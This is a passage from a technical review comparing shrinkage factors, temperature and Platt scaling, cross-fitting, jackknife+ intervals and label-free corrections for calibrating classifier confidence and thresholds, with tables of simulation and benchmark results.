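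On average, shrinkage brought the slope closer to 1, and the bootstrap factor usually came closest. But shrinkage also made the slopes vary more from one training set to the next. The table combines both effects into a typical error, for scenarios with five real predictors in which half the patients had the outcome. A typical error of 1 would be perfect, and 2 means that the slope was typically too high or too low by a factor of about 2.

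| Patients | No shrinkage | Heuristic factor | Bootstrap factor | Ridge regression | Firth's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

Ridge regression is regression with weight decay, with its strength chosen here by cross-validation. Firth's correction is a penalty of fixed strength that removes most of the small-sample exaggeration.

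With 30 or 50 patients, the heuristic factor was worse than no correction, probably because χ² is often close to *p* in samples that small. With five predictors, the factor is 0.17 when χ² is 6 and 0.09 when χ² is 5.5, so a trivial difference in fit nearly halves every coefficient. If χ² falls below 5, the factor is negative and reverses the predictions. With 500 patients, all the methods worked well, but there was little to correct.

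Across individual training sets within a scenario, the amount of shrinkage a method applied usually correlated negatively with the amount needed. Firth's correction was the exception, though it shrank the coefficients only a little.

The heuristic formula may explain this. Suppose eight predictors usually give a χ² of about 41. If chance makes them look stronger in one sample, with a χ² of 55, and weaker in another, with a χ² of 27, the factors are 0.85 and 0.70. The first sample's coefficients are more exaggerated and need more shrinkage, but the formula shrinks them less. Any correction based on how well a model fits its training data could have the same problem, including one for a neural network's threshold.

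Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, looked at the uncertainty within single data sets. Two of their models predicted patients' blood pressure a year later from seven predictors, and a third predicted children's lung capacity from four. These are linear regressions, which predict a quantity instead of a probability, but the shrinkage works the same way. The researchers drew 1,000 bootstrap samples for each model and recorded the spread of the calibration slopes as well as their average:

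| Model | People | Bootstrap factor | Middle 95% of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, low-risk patients | 262 | 0.94 | 0.77 to 1.18 |
| Same model | 100 | 0.82 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Same model | 50 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 1.21 |
| Blood pressure, high-risk patients | 253 | 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.10 |
| Same model | 50 | 0.84 | 0.52 to 1.10 |
| Lung capacity, children | 654 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

With 50 low-risk patients, the estimated shrinkage of the coefficients is 22%, but the data are also compatible with shrinking them by more than half or not at all. Predicted blood pressure differed between the two ends of that range by more than 10 mmHg for ten patients, and by more than 15 mmHg for three of them. The lung model, whose predictors explained 81% of the variation, stayed stable even with 20 children.

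Riley and colleagues also simulated logistic regressions with 5 real and 15 useless predictors, using 500 training sets at each of ten sizes from 100 to 1,000 patients. At the smallest sizes, some methods produced calibration slopes from about 0 to 5. When the model needed a lot of shrinkage, the bootstrap factor varied considerably less than the heuristic one. They conclude that shrinkage methods are "more unreliable when needed most".

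### Later replies

The newest large simulation separates the average error of the two factors from their variability. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, generated 15,000 scenarios at random, with 250 training sets in each, and kept the roughly 14,000 that gave sensible results. The heuristic factor was wrong on average, in a direction that depended on how well the model could separate the outcomes:

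| C-statistic | Average error, heuristic factor | Average error, bootstrap factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.65 | −0.144 | +0.017 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | −0.005 | +0.018 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | +0.097 | −0.018 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | +0.131 | −0.033 |

A positive error means too little shrinkage, so the heuristic corrects too little when the classes are easy to separate, as they are for a good image classifier. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, explain that the formula assumes $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is similar for all patients. In a model that separates the classes well, this product is near zero for some patients and near 0.25 for others.

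Pate and colleagues recommend the bootstrap factor, but their own test on intensive-care records is less clear-cut. They repeatedly drew small samples from 20,413 patients, fitted models with 10 predictors to detect kidney injury, and measured the calibration slope on all the patients:

| Patients in sample | Average heuristic factor | Average bootstrap factor | Average slope on all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
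| 100 | 0.254 | 0.425 | 0.286 |
| 250 | 0.540 | 0.660 | 0.564 |
| 500 | 0.721 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 0.848 | 0.875 | 0.870 |

The heuristic's average was closer to the slope for the three smaller samples. With 20 predictors, it was closer for three of the four sample sizes. This test favours the heuristic because the C-statistic was about 0.7, where the heuristic has little average error.

Their simulations also change the explanation of why shrinkage fails in small samples. In many scenarios, the bootstrap factor varied less than the slope it was meant to estimate. Some training sets exaggerate the coefficients badly and others hardly at all, but the bootstrap gives them all a similar correction. The problem is then less that the estimate is noisy than that it doesn't reflect how exaggerated the coefficients are in a particular training set. A fixed correction factor taken from experience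 with other models would have the same weakness.

Pavlou and colleagues are more favourable to shrinkage, because they judge it by how often the corrected model has an acceptable slope, between 0.85 and 1.15. They chose training sets large enough for an uncorrected model to have a median slope of 0.9. With six predictors, the bootstrap factor raised the chance of an acceptable slope only from 60% to 65%, but it helped more when there were more predictors. With ten predictors, an 80% chance of an acceptable slope required 2,460 patients without correction and about 2,000 with it.

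They found the same in records of 16,679 heart-valve operations. With training sets of 2,250 or 2,740 patients and 11 predictors, every shrinkage method they tried raised the chance of an acceptable slope. They recommend collecting enough data for an uncorrected model and then shrinking the model anyway, unless it has very few predictors. This fits the earlier results, because these training sets are far larger than the ones where shrinkage did harm.

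The choice of method may also explain some of the bad results. Van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage* that much of the criticism of shrinkage comes from using standard methods with a single penalty chosen by cross-validation, and that readily available alternatives may do better. This argument applies more to ridge regression in the table above than to the heuristic and bootstrap factors.

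### A network with no training errors

None of these factors carries over to a deep network that classifies every training example correctly. The heuristic factor can even be negative. Suppose a network with a million weights has a training loss near zero on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or 2.303, per image. The model chi-squared is therefore about 2 × 50,000 × 2.303, or 230,000, and the factor is (230,000 − 1,000,000)/230,000, or about −3.3.

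Replacing the number of weights with a smaller effective number would make the factor positive. But χ² would still be uninformative, because it is at its maximum, as it would be for a network that had memorised random labels. Any useful information in the formula would have to come from the effective number.

The theory behind SLOE requires a finite maximum-likelihood solution, which doesn't exist for a network that separates its training data perfectly. When the network has more weights than examples, the matrix that SLOE inverts also has no inverse. Weight decay would fix both problems, but the equations for α and σ apply only to models trained without it.

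If only the last layer were treated as a logistic regression, with the earlier layers as fixed predictors, the shrinkage factor would probably be close to 1, however overconfident the network was. The last layer often has fewer weights than there are training images, and the calculation would ignore that the earlier layers were trained on the same labels. That training is also why Feldman and Zhang missed nearly all of the images' influence when they retrained only the last layer. The random first layer in the study of empirical Bayes avoids this problem because it was not trained on the labels.

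The bootstrap can still be applied to a deep network, but its estimate would be too optimistic. A sample drawn with replacement contains about 63% of the original images. Suppose the refitted network classifies all of these correctly, and 85% of the rest. Its accuracy on the original data is then 0.63 × 100% + 0.37 × 85%, or about 94%, although its accuracy on new images is 85%. This overlap biases the estimate much less for a regression with few predictors, which can't memorise individual patients. For a network, the engineer would have to score only the images that each refit left out, and would have to train the network many times.

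## Comparisons of cross-fitting, small calibration sets and label-free corrections

An engineer can retrain a network a few times and score each training example with a version that never saw it, or may be able to avoid retraining by labeling a few dozen new examples. Researchers have tested both alternatives to the correction factor far more often than the factor itself.

### Platt's remedies

The problem is older than deep learning. A support vector machine, a popular classifier of the 1990s, gives each input a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other, but no probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, turned the scores into probabilities with a sigmoid curve:

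$$P(y = 1 \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Af + B}},$$

where *f* is the score and *A* and *B* are fitted numbers. If *f* is the difference between two logits, temperature scaling is the special case with *B* = 0 and *A* = −1/*T*.

Fitting *A* and *B* to the training examples is a problem because their scores are biased. Training a support vector machine gives some of them a score of exactly 1 or −1, which new examples rarely have. Platt instead fit the sigmoid to scores from outside the training set, either by holding out 30% of the data or by cross-validation.

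Platt also softened the labels. As Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, set out the formula, the targets for the two classes are

$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2},$$

where *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 30 positive and 98 negative examples, the targets are 0.969 and 0.010 instead of 1 and 0. The sigmoid then has a finite best fit even when the scores separate the classes perfectly.

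Softening the targets matters mainly in small samples. With 25,000 examples in each class, the positive target is 0.99996, which hardly limits an overfitted network's confidence.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting gets unseen scores without setting any data aside permanently. To choose a threshold this way, an engineer would:

1. Split the labelled examples at random into five parts, called folds.
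2. Train a network on four of the folds.
3. Record its confidence on each example in the fifth fold, and whether it was right.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until each fold has been the one left out.
5. Pool the results and choose the threshold on them.
6. Train the final network on all the examples and use that threshold.

In the earlier invented example, this would let the engineer estimate the unseen columns of the table. The coverage threshold would be near 0.8 and the threshold for 95% accuracy near 0.9, and neither would need a correction factor.

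Cross-fitting requires as much computation as five full trainings, compared with one for a correction factor. The five fold networks each train on 80% of the data, which adds up to four full trainings, and the final network is the fifth. Each fold needs a network trained from scratch, because Feldman and Zhang's shortcut of retraining only the last layer would hide most of the confidence gap.

The main calibration tool in scikit-learn cross-fits automatically. By default it keeps all the fold classifiers, fits a correction to each, and averages their probabilities. This usually makes predictions slightly more accurate, but every new input has to go through all the classifiers. The other setting follows the steps above and keeps only one classifier, trained on all the data. The tool can also fit a correction to an already trained classifier without retraining it, but users have to make sure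 the calibration data are new to the classifier.

Cross-fitted scores differ slightly from the final network's scores because the fold networks are trained on less data and are usually a little less accurate. A threshold chosen for accuracy will therefore probably be slightly too strict. Near-duplicates cause the opposite error, because a fold network may score a photograph after training on an almost identical one.

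### The jackknife+ and training residuals

Statisticians have worked out what guarantee this kind of refitting can give when a model predicts a number, such as a house price. Suppose an engineer wants an interval around each prediction that contains the true value 90% of the time. The simple method uses the training residuals, the differences between the predictions and the true values on the training data. The engineer finds the size that 90% of the residuals stay below, then subtracts it from each new prediction and adds it to get the two ends of the interval.

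These intervals are too narrow because the model was fitted to make those residuals small. In a linear regression with 100 examples, 50 normally distributed predictors and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the training residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.71. Errors on new examples have a standard deviation of about 1.42, because errors in the 50 coefficients add to the noise. A 90% interval based on the training residuals therefore contains the true value only about 59% of the time. With 100 predictors, the model would fit every training example exactly and the intervals would have no width.

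The jackknife instead uses leave-one-out residuals,

$$R_i = \bigl|y_i - \hat\mu_{-i}(x_i)\bigr|,$$

where $\hat\mu_{-i}$ is the model fitted without example *i*. In this regression they are about twice as large as the training residuals, which makes the intervals about the right width. The jackknife usually works well, but it can fail when leaving out one example changes the model a lot.

*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) also changed the centre of the interval. For a new input *x*, each leave-one-out model gives a lower limit, $\hat\mu_{-i}(x) - R_i$, and an upper limit, $\hat\mu_{-i}(x) + R_i$. For a 90% target, the interval runs from roughly the 10th percentile of the lower limits to the 90th percentile of the upper limits. Every prediction now comes from a model trained without one example, so the method treats the new input and the training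 examples the same way.

That symmetry is enough for a guarantee. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that the plain jackknife can have no assumption-free guarantee, while jackknife+ intervals with a target of 1 − α contain the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α. A 90% target therefore guarantees only 80% coverage, although coverage in experiments was usually close to 90%. The data must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which rules out a steady change over time.

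Retraining a large network once for each left-out example is far too slow, but retraining it once per fold takes much less compute. If the model is already an average of many models fitted to random resamples of the data, each example's left-out prediction can come from the models that weren't trained on it, with no extra training. The guarantee covers intervals around single predictions, but it doesn't limit the error rate among the predictions that a confidence threshold accepts.

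*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how little training examples can add to such a guarantee. Suppose an engineer has the residuals of 99 unseen cases and wants a limit that has a 90% chance of exceeding a new residual. The 90th smallest residual will do. If the engineer adds 20 cases that were used to fit the model, then in the worst case the model fits all 20 perfectly and their residuals are the 20 smallest. The engineer then needs the 110th smallest of 119, which is the same residual as before. Each reused case raises the required rank by one. With no unseen cases, only an infinite limit is guaranteed to work. Ordinary models may do much better than this worst case, but anyone using a correction factor has to assume that they do.

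### How many held-out labels are enough

The number of calibration examples needed depends on how much the engineer wants to learn from them. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared Platt's sigmoid with isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing step function from scores to probabilities, and studied how much data each needs. The scikit-learn guide cites the paper for its advice that isotonic regression needs more than about 1,000 examples to do as well as the sigmoid or better.

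A temperature is a single number, so it needs fewer. For two-class predictions that are calibrated at 92% confidence, about the most informative level, the standard error of 1/*T* is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,m^2 p(1-p)}},$$

where *m* is the difference between the logits, here 2.4, and *p* the confidence. That is 0.48 with 10 labels, 0.15 with 100 and 0.05 with 1,000. Ten labels can reveal that a network needs a temperature of 4, but they can't distinguish 1.2 from 1.

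*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, published in November 2026, tests a recipe for correcting Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options, with such small samples. The test used 1,065 synthetic questions labelled by a language model. The recipe sorts the questions into four groups by type and number of options and gives each group its own temperature. The average ECE over the groups fell from 0.143 before correction to 0.089 with 10 labels per group and 0.078 with 320.

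More flexible corrections needed more labels. Platt scaling needed 20 labels per group to bring the ECE below 65% of its original value, a histogram that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin needed 40, and isotonic regression needed 80. Platt scaling beat temperature scaling from 40 labels per group upward, and reached an ECE of 0.046 with 320.

Calibration with 10 labels probably worked partly because Laya was so overconfident. On questions with 12 options, the best temperature was 4.2 times the one already in use. If a network were only slightly overconfident, there would be much less error to detect with so few labels.

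Even a held-out correction looks too good on the examples used to fit it. The recipe shows this by measuring each correction on both the fitting data and the left-out folds:

| Correction | ECE on the data used to fit it | ECE on left-out folds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature per group | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| Platt scaling per group | 0.035 | 0.078 |
| Histogram per group | 0.000 | 0.059 |
| Isotonic regression per group | 0.000 | 0.108 |

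The last column comes from one random split, and the order of the methods changed in others. Cross-fitting adds very little computation here, because the correction has to be refitted but the model does not. All the calculations in the recipe took about 21 milliseconds.

Guaranteeing a threshold's error rate takes more labels. If the threshold is fixed in advance, showing with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted predictions are wrong requires 59 accepted examples with no errors, 93 with one error, or 124 with two. Trying several thresholds on the same examples raises these numbers.

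These numbers are small compared with most training sets. Five hundred images are 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, whereas Sponner and colleagues held out 20%. An engineer about to train a network loses very little accuracy by setting 500 images aside. The correction factor is attractive mainly when training is over and new labels are hard to get.

### Where held-out corrections did harm

A calibration set doesn't guarantee an improvement. When the recipe fitted one temperature for all of Laya's questions, the ECE over the whole set rose from 0.073 to 0.173. Questions with three to five options needed sharper probabilities (0.75 times the existing temperature), while those with 12 options needed flatter ones (4.2 times). The single fitted multiplier, 2.43, was too high for the first group and too low for the second.

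Separate thresholds solved most of the problem. The table shows what happened when the target was an error of at most 10%, with thresholds chosen on four folds and tested on the fifth:

| Method | Questions accepted | Error among them |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original confidences | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold, after a temperature per group | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| One threshold per group, original confidences | 45.4% | 10.3% |

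An engineer with labels for each group can therefore set the thresholds directly, without recalibrating. None of the three met the target reliably, as in Bacellar's experiment. The first two missed it in all ten random splits, and the third missed it in six.

Two large benchmarks from 2026 show how often standard corrections help. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, applied five corrections to 21 classifiers on two-class problems with tabular data, meaning rows and columns like a spreadsheet. They held out part of the training data to fit each correction and measured the change in cross-entropy on separate test data:

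| Correction | Average change in cross-entropy | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.17% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% |

Beta calibration fits a more flexible curve than Platt scaling, and Venn–Abers is related to isotonic regression. Isotonic regression made cross-entropy slightly worse on average. Platt scaling did well on average because some of its gains were very large, but it failed to help in half the cases.

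The best classifiers gained least from correction. CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and TabICL, a network pretrained for tables, usually had lower cross-entropy without it. But each corrected classifier also had fewer training examples, because some had gone into the calibration set. As Manokhin and Grønhaug point out, the benchmark can't separate the effect of the smaller training set from any harm done by the correction itself. If the smaller training set raised the cross-entropy, cross-fitting or a correction factor would avoid that increase.

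In CalArena, the classifiers stay fixed, so only the correction changes. Berta and colleagues ranked methods by their win rate, the average share of the other methods that each one beats. They scored every method by its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened, and included the uncorrected classifier as a competitor:

| Benchmark | Experiments | Best correction | No correction |
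|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular models, two classes | 832 | about 0.6 | about 0.5 |
| Newer tabular models, two classes | 314 | above 0.7 | below 0.5 |
| Image networks, two classes | 13 | above 0.8 | below 0.2 |
| Image networks, several classes | 20 | about 0.95 | below 0.2 |

Image networks clearly benefit from a held-out correction, though win rates don't show by how much. On the classical tabular models, most corrections barely helped, and histogram binning did worse than no correction. It scored well on ECE, but it gives every prediction in a bin the same confidence, which loses information about which predictions to trust.

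Corrections with many parameters can also overfit the calibration set. The matrix method that did best in the multiclass tests has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, and without its penalties it hardly improved on a single temperature. Both benchmarks fitted every correction on held-out data, so neither shows how a correction based on training scores would have ranked.

### Corrections without labels

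Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful and are enough to set a threshold for coverage, but calibrating with them is harder. Unsupervised temperature scaling, from about 2019, was an attempt to fit a temperature on unlabelled inputs, such as some of the test images, just before the network went into use.

A label-free correction has to assume something about the missing labels. The invented classifier from earlier had a mean confidence of 0.882 on 1,000 unseen examples and was right on 850 of them. If it had been right on 930, its confidences could have been the same, but it would have needed a temperature below 1 instead of above 1. No calculation based on the confidences alone can distinguish these cases.

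One way to supply the missing information is to learn it from similar cases that have labels. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, did this for image classes with no calibration examples. Their system uses conformal prediction, which gives a short list of possible labels for each image and aims to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The list includes a label if its probability is above a cutoff. If every class has the same cutoff, the list omits the right label much more often for difficult classes than for easy ones.

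For each class with at least 25 calibration examples, Octadion and colleagues measured how far the ideal cutoff was from the shared one. They then used a regression to predict this offset from nine features of the class. One is the number of examples of the class. The other eight come from the last layer of a trained network, for example how close the weights for "radio" lie to those of other audio equipment. Classes whose weights lie close to those of others are easily confused and tend to need a looser cutoff. The regression gives an offset for every class, including those without calibration examples.

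Octadion and colleagues then multiplied the predicted offsets by a shrinkage factor chosen on the labeled classes, which was only about 0.1 on ImageNet. Finally, they shifted every cutoff by the same constant to restore the overall rate of 90%.

They tested the method by deleting the calibration data of 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In one of these classes, the lists originally included the right label only 65.8% of the time. The method lowered the probability cutoff from 3.4% to 1.9%, and the rate rose to 75.0%. Cutoffs chosen with the test labels would have raised it to 80.3%.

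Over five random splits, the rate for the worst of the 300 classes rose by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0), while the average list length stayed the same. The best of the eight existing methods compared gained 1.6 points, with an interval that included zero. Grouping classes with similar features alone gained 5.4 points, so the regression may add little. The rate fell slightly for 43% of classes.

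The result is encouraging for predicting a correction from other cases, but it depended on shrinking the predicted offsets heavily. At full strength, the offsets made the worst class 58 points worse than with the chosen shrinkage. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with many rare species, the predicted offsets were in the wrong direction, and the system shrank them to zero. It could detect this only because other classes had labels. An engineer who borrows a correction factor for a network with no held-out labels cannot make this check.

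The test classes were also unusually favourable, because the network had trained on plenty of images of them and only the calibration images were missing. When Octadion and colleagues perturbed the weights of these classes to resemble those of truly rare ones, the gain of 5.8 points became a loss of 1.4. The formal guarantee covers only the overall rate for classes with calibration data.

### Held-out data go out of date

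Held-out labels can also mislead if conditions change after they are collected. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, measured this with 40 million records of online advertisements shown over ten days in October 2014. Liu trained three models to predict whether a user would click, using two overlapping five-day periods, and tested each model on the four days after each period. For every test day, Liu fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the preceding six hours.

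That made 48 recalibrations, and 16 of them increased the ECE. With two other random seeds, the numbers were 14 and 17. Each correction used at least 620,000 records, so small samples can't explain the increases. In the worst case, a logistic regression's click predictions had been 0.7 percentage points too low on average the evening before, so Platt scaling raised them. The next day, the uncorrected predictions were 0.3 points too high, and the correction increased the ECE from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

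In the best case, recalibration cut the ECE by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038. But all the models were already well calibrated, with an ECE of at most 0.012 in the main run, so ordinary day-to-day changes could easily outweigh the error that the correction removed. Recalibration can remove much more error from an image network with an ECE of 0.165, like the one Guo and colleagues corrected.

Spreading the labels over a longer time helped more than collecting more of them. On the three later test days, corrections fitted on six hours of data did harm in 13 to 17 of 36 cases, depending on the seed. This fell to 3 to 5 cases with 12 hours of data, but rose to 9 to 11 with 24 hours. When Liu drew a sample from the 12 hours no larger than one hour's data, it kept 88% of the advantage that the full 12 hours had over a single hour. These results come from one ten-day log, so the best length may differ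 for other data.

Liu also tried recalibrating only when the model looked poorly calibrated on the most recent data, but recent error predicted the next day's error poorly. A cutoff chosen on the first training period brought no benefit on the second, where the average ECE was 0.0082, compared with 0.0081 for always using isotonic regression and 0.0083 for never recalibrating.

Temperature correction also helps less when the kind of input differs from the data used to fit it. When temperatures in the Laya recipe were fitted on six of its seven question sets and tested on the seventh, the average ECE fell only to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when the folds mixed all the sets. The correction helped 31 of the 33 model versions with mixed folds, but only 21 with a whole set held out.

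Changes in the data over time weaken the case for a calibration set, but they are no reason to prefer a correction factor. The training data are usually at least as old as the held-out data, so a threshold based on them is affected by the same changes and also by the confidence gap. A few hundred recent labels, collected over several days, would help with both problems.

### What each method needs

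The table compares the options for an engineer who has a training set and wants a threshold or calibrated confidences for new data.

| Method | Labels beyond the training set | Retraining | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction factor on a training-set threshold | None | None | The factor suits this network, data and target | None |
| Platt's softened labels on training scores | None | None | Training scores resemble new ones | None |
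| Cross-fitting with five folds | None | Five trainings in total, if one network is kept | The fold networks behave like the final one | None for the threshold by itself |
| Jackknife+ (numerical predictions) | None | One fit per example, fewer with folds | Exchangeable data | Intervals contain the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α |
| Temperature from a calibration set | Tens to hundreds | None if the labels are new | New data resemble the calibration set | None by itself |
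| Threshold with a statistical bound | Hundreds or more | None if the labels are new | New data come from the same source | Error below the target with a chosen probability |
| Coverage threshold from unlabelled inputs | None, but hundreds of new inputs | None | Later inputs resemble these | Coverage close to the target with a chosen probability |
| Unsupervised temperature scaling | None, but new inputs | None | Confidences reveal enough about the missing labels | None on accuracy |
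| Predicted Class Correction | Calibration labels for other classes | None | Similar classes need similar offsets | Overall rate for classes with labels, none for the rest |
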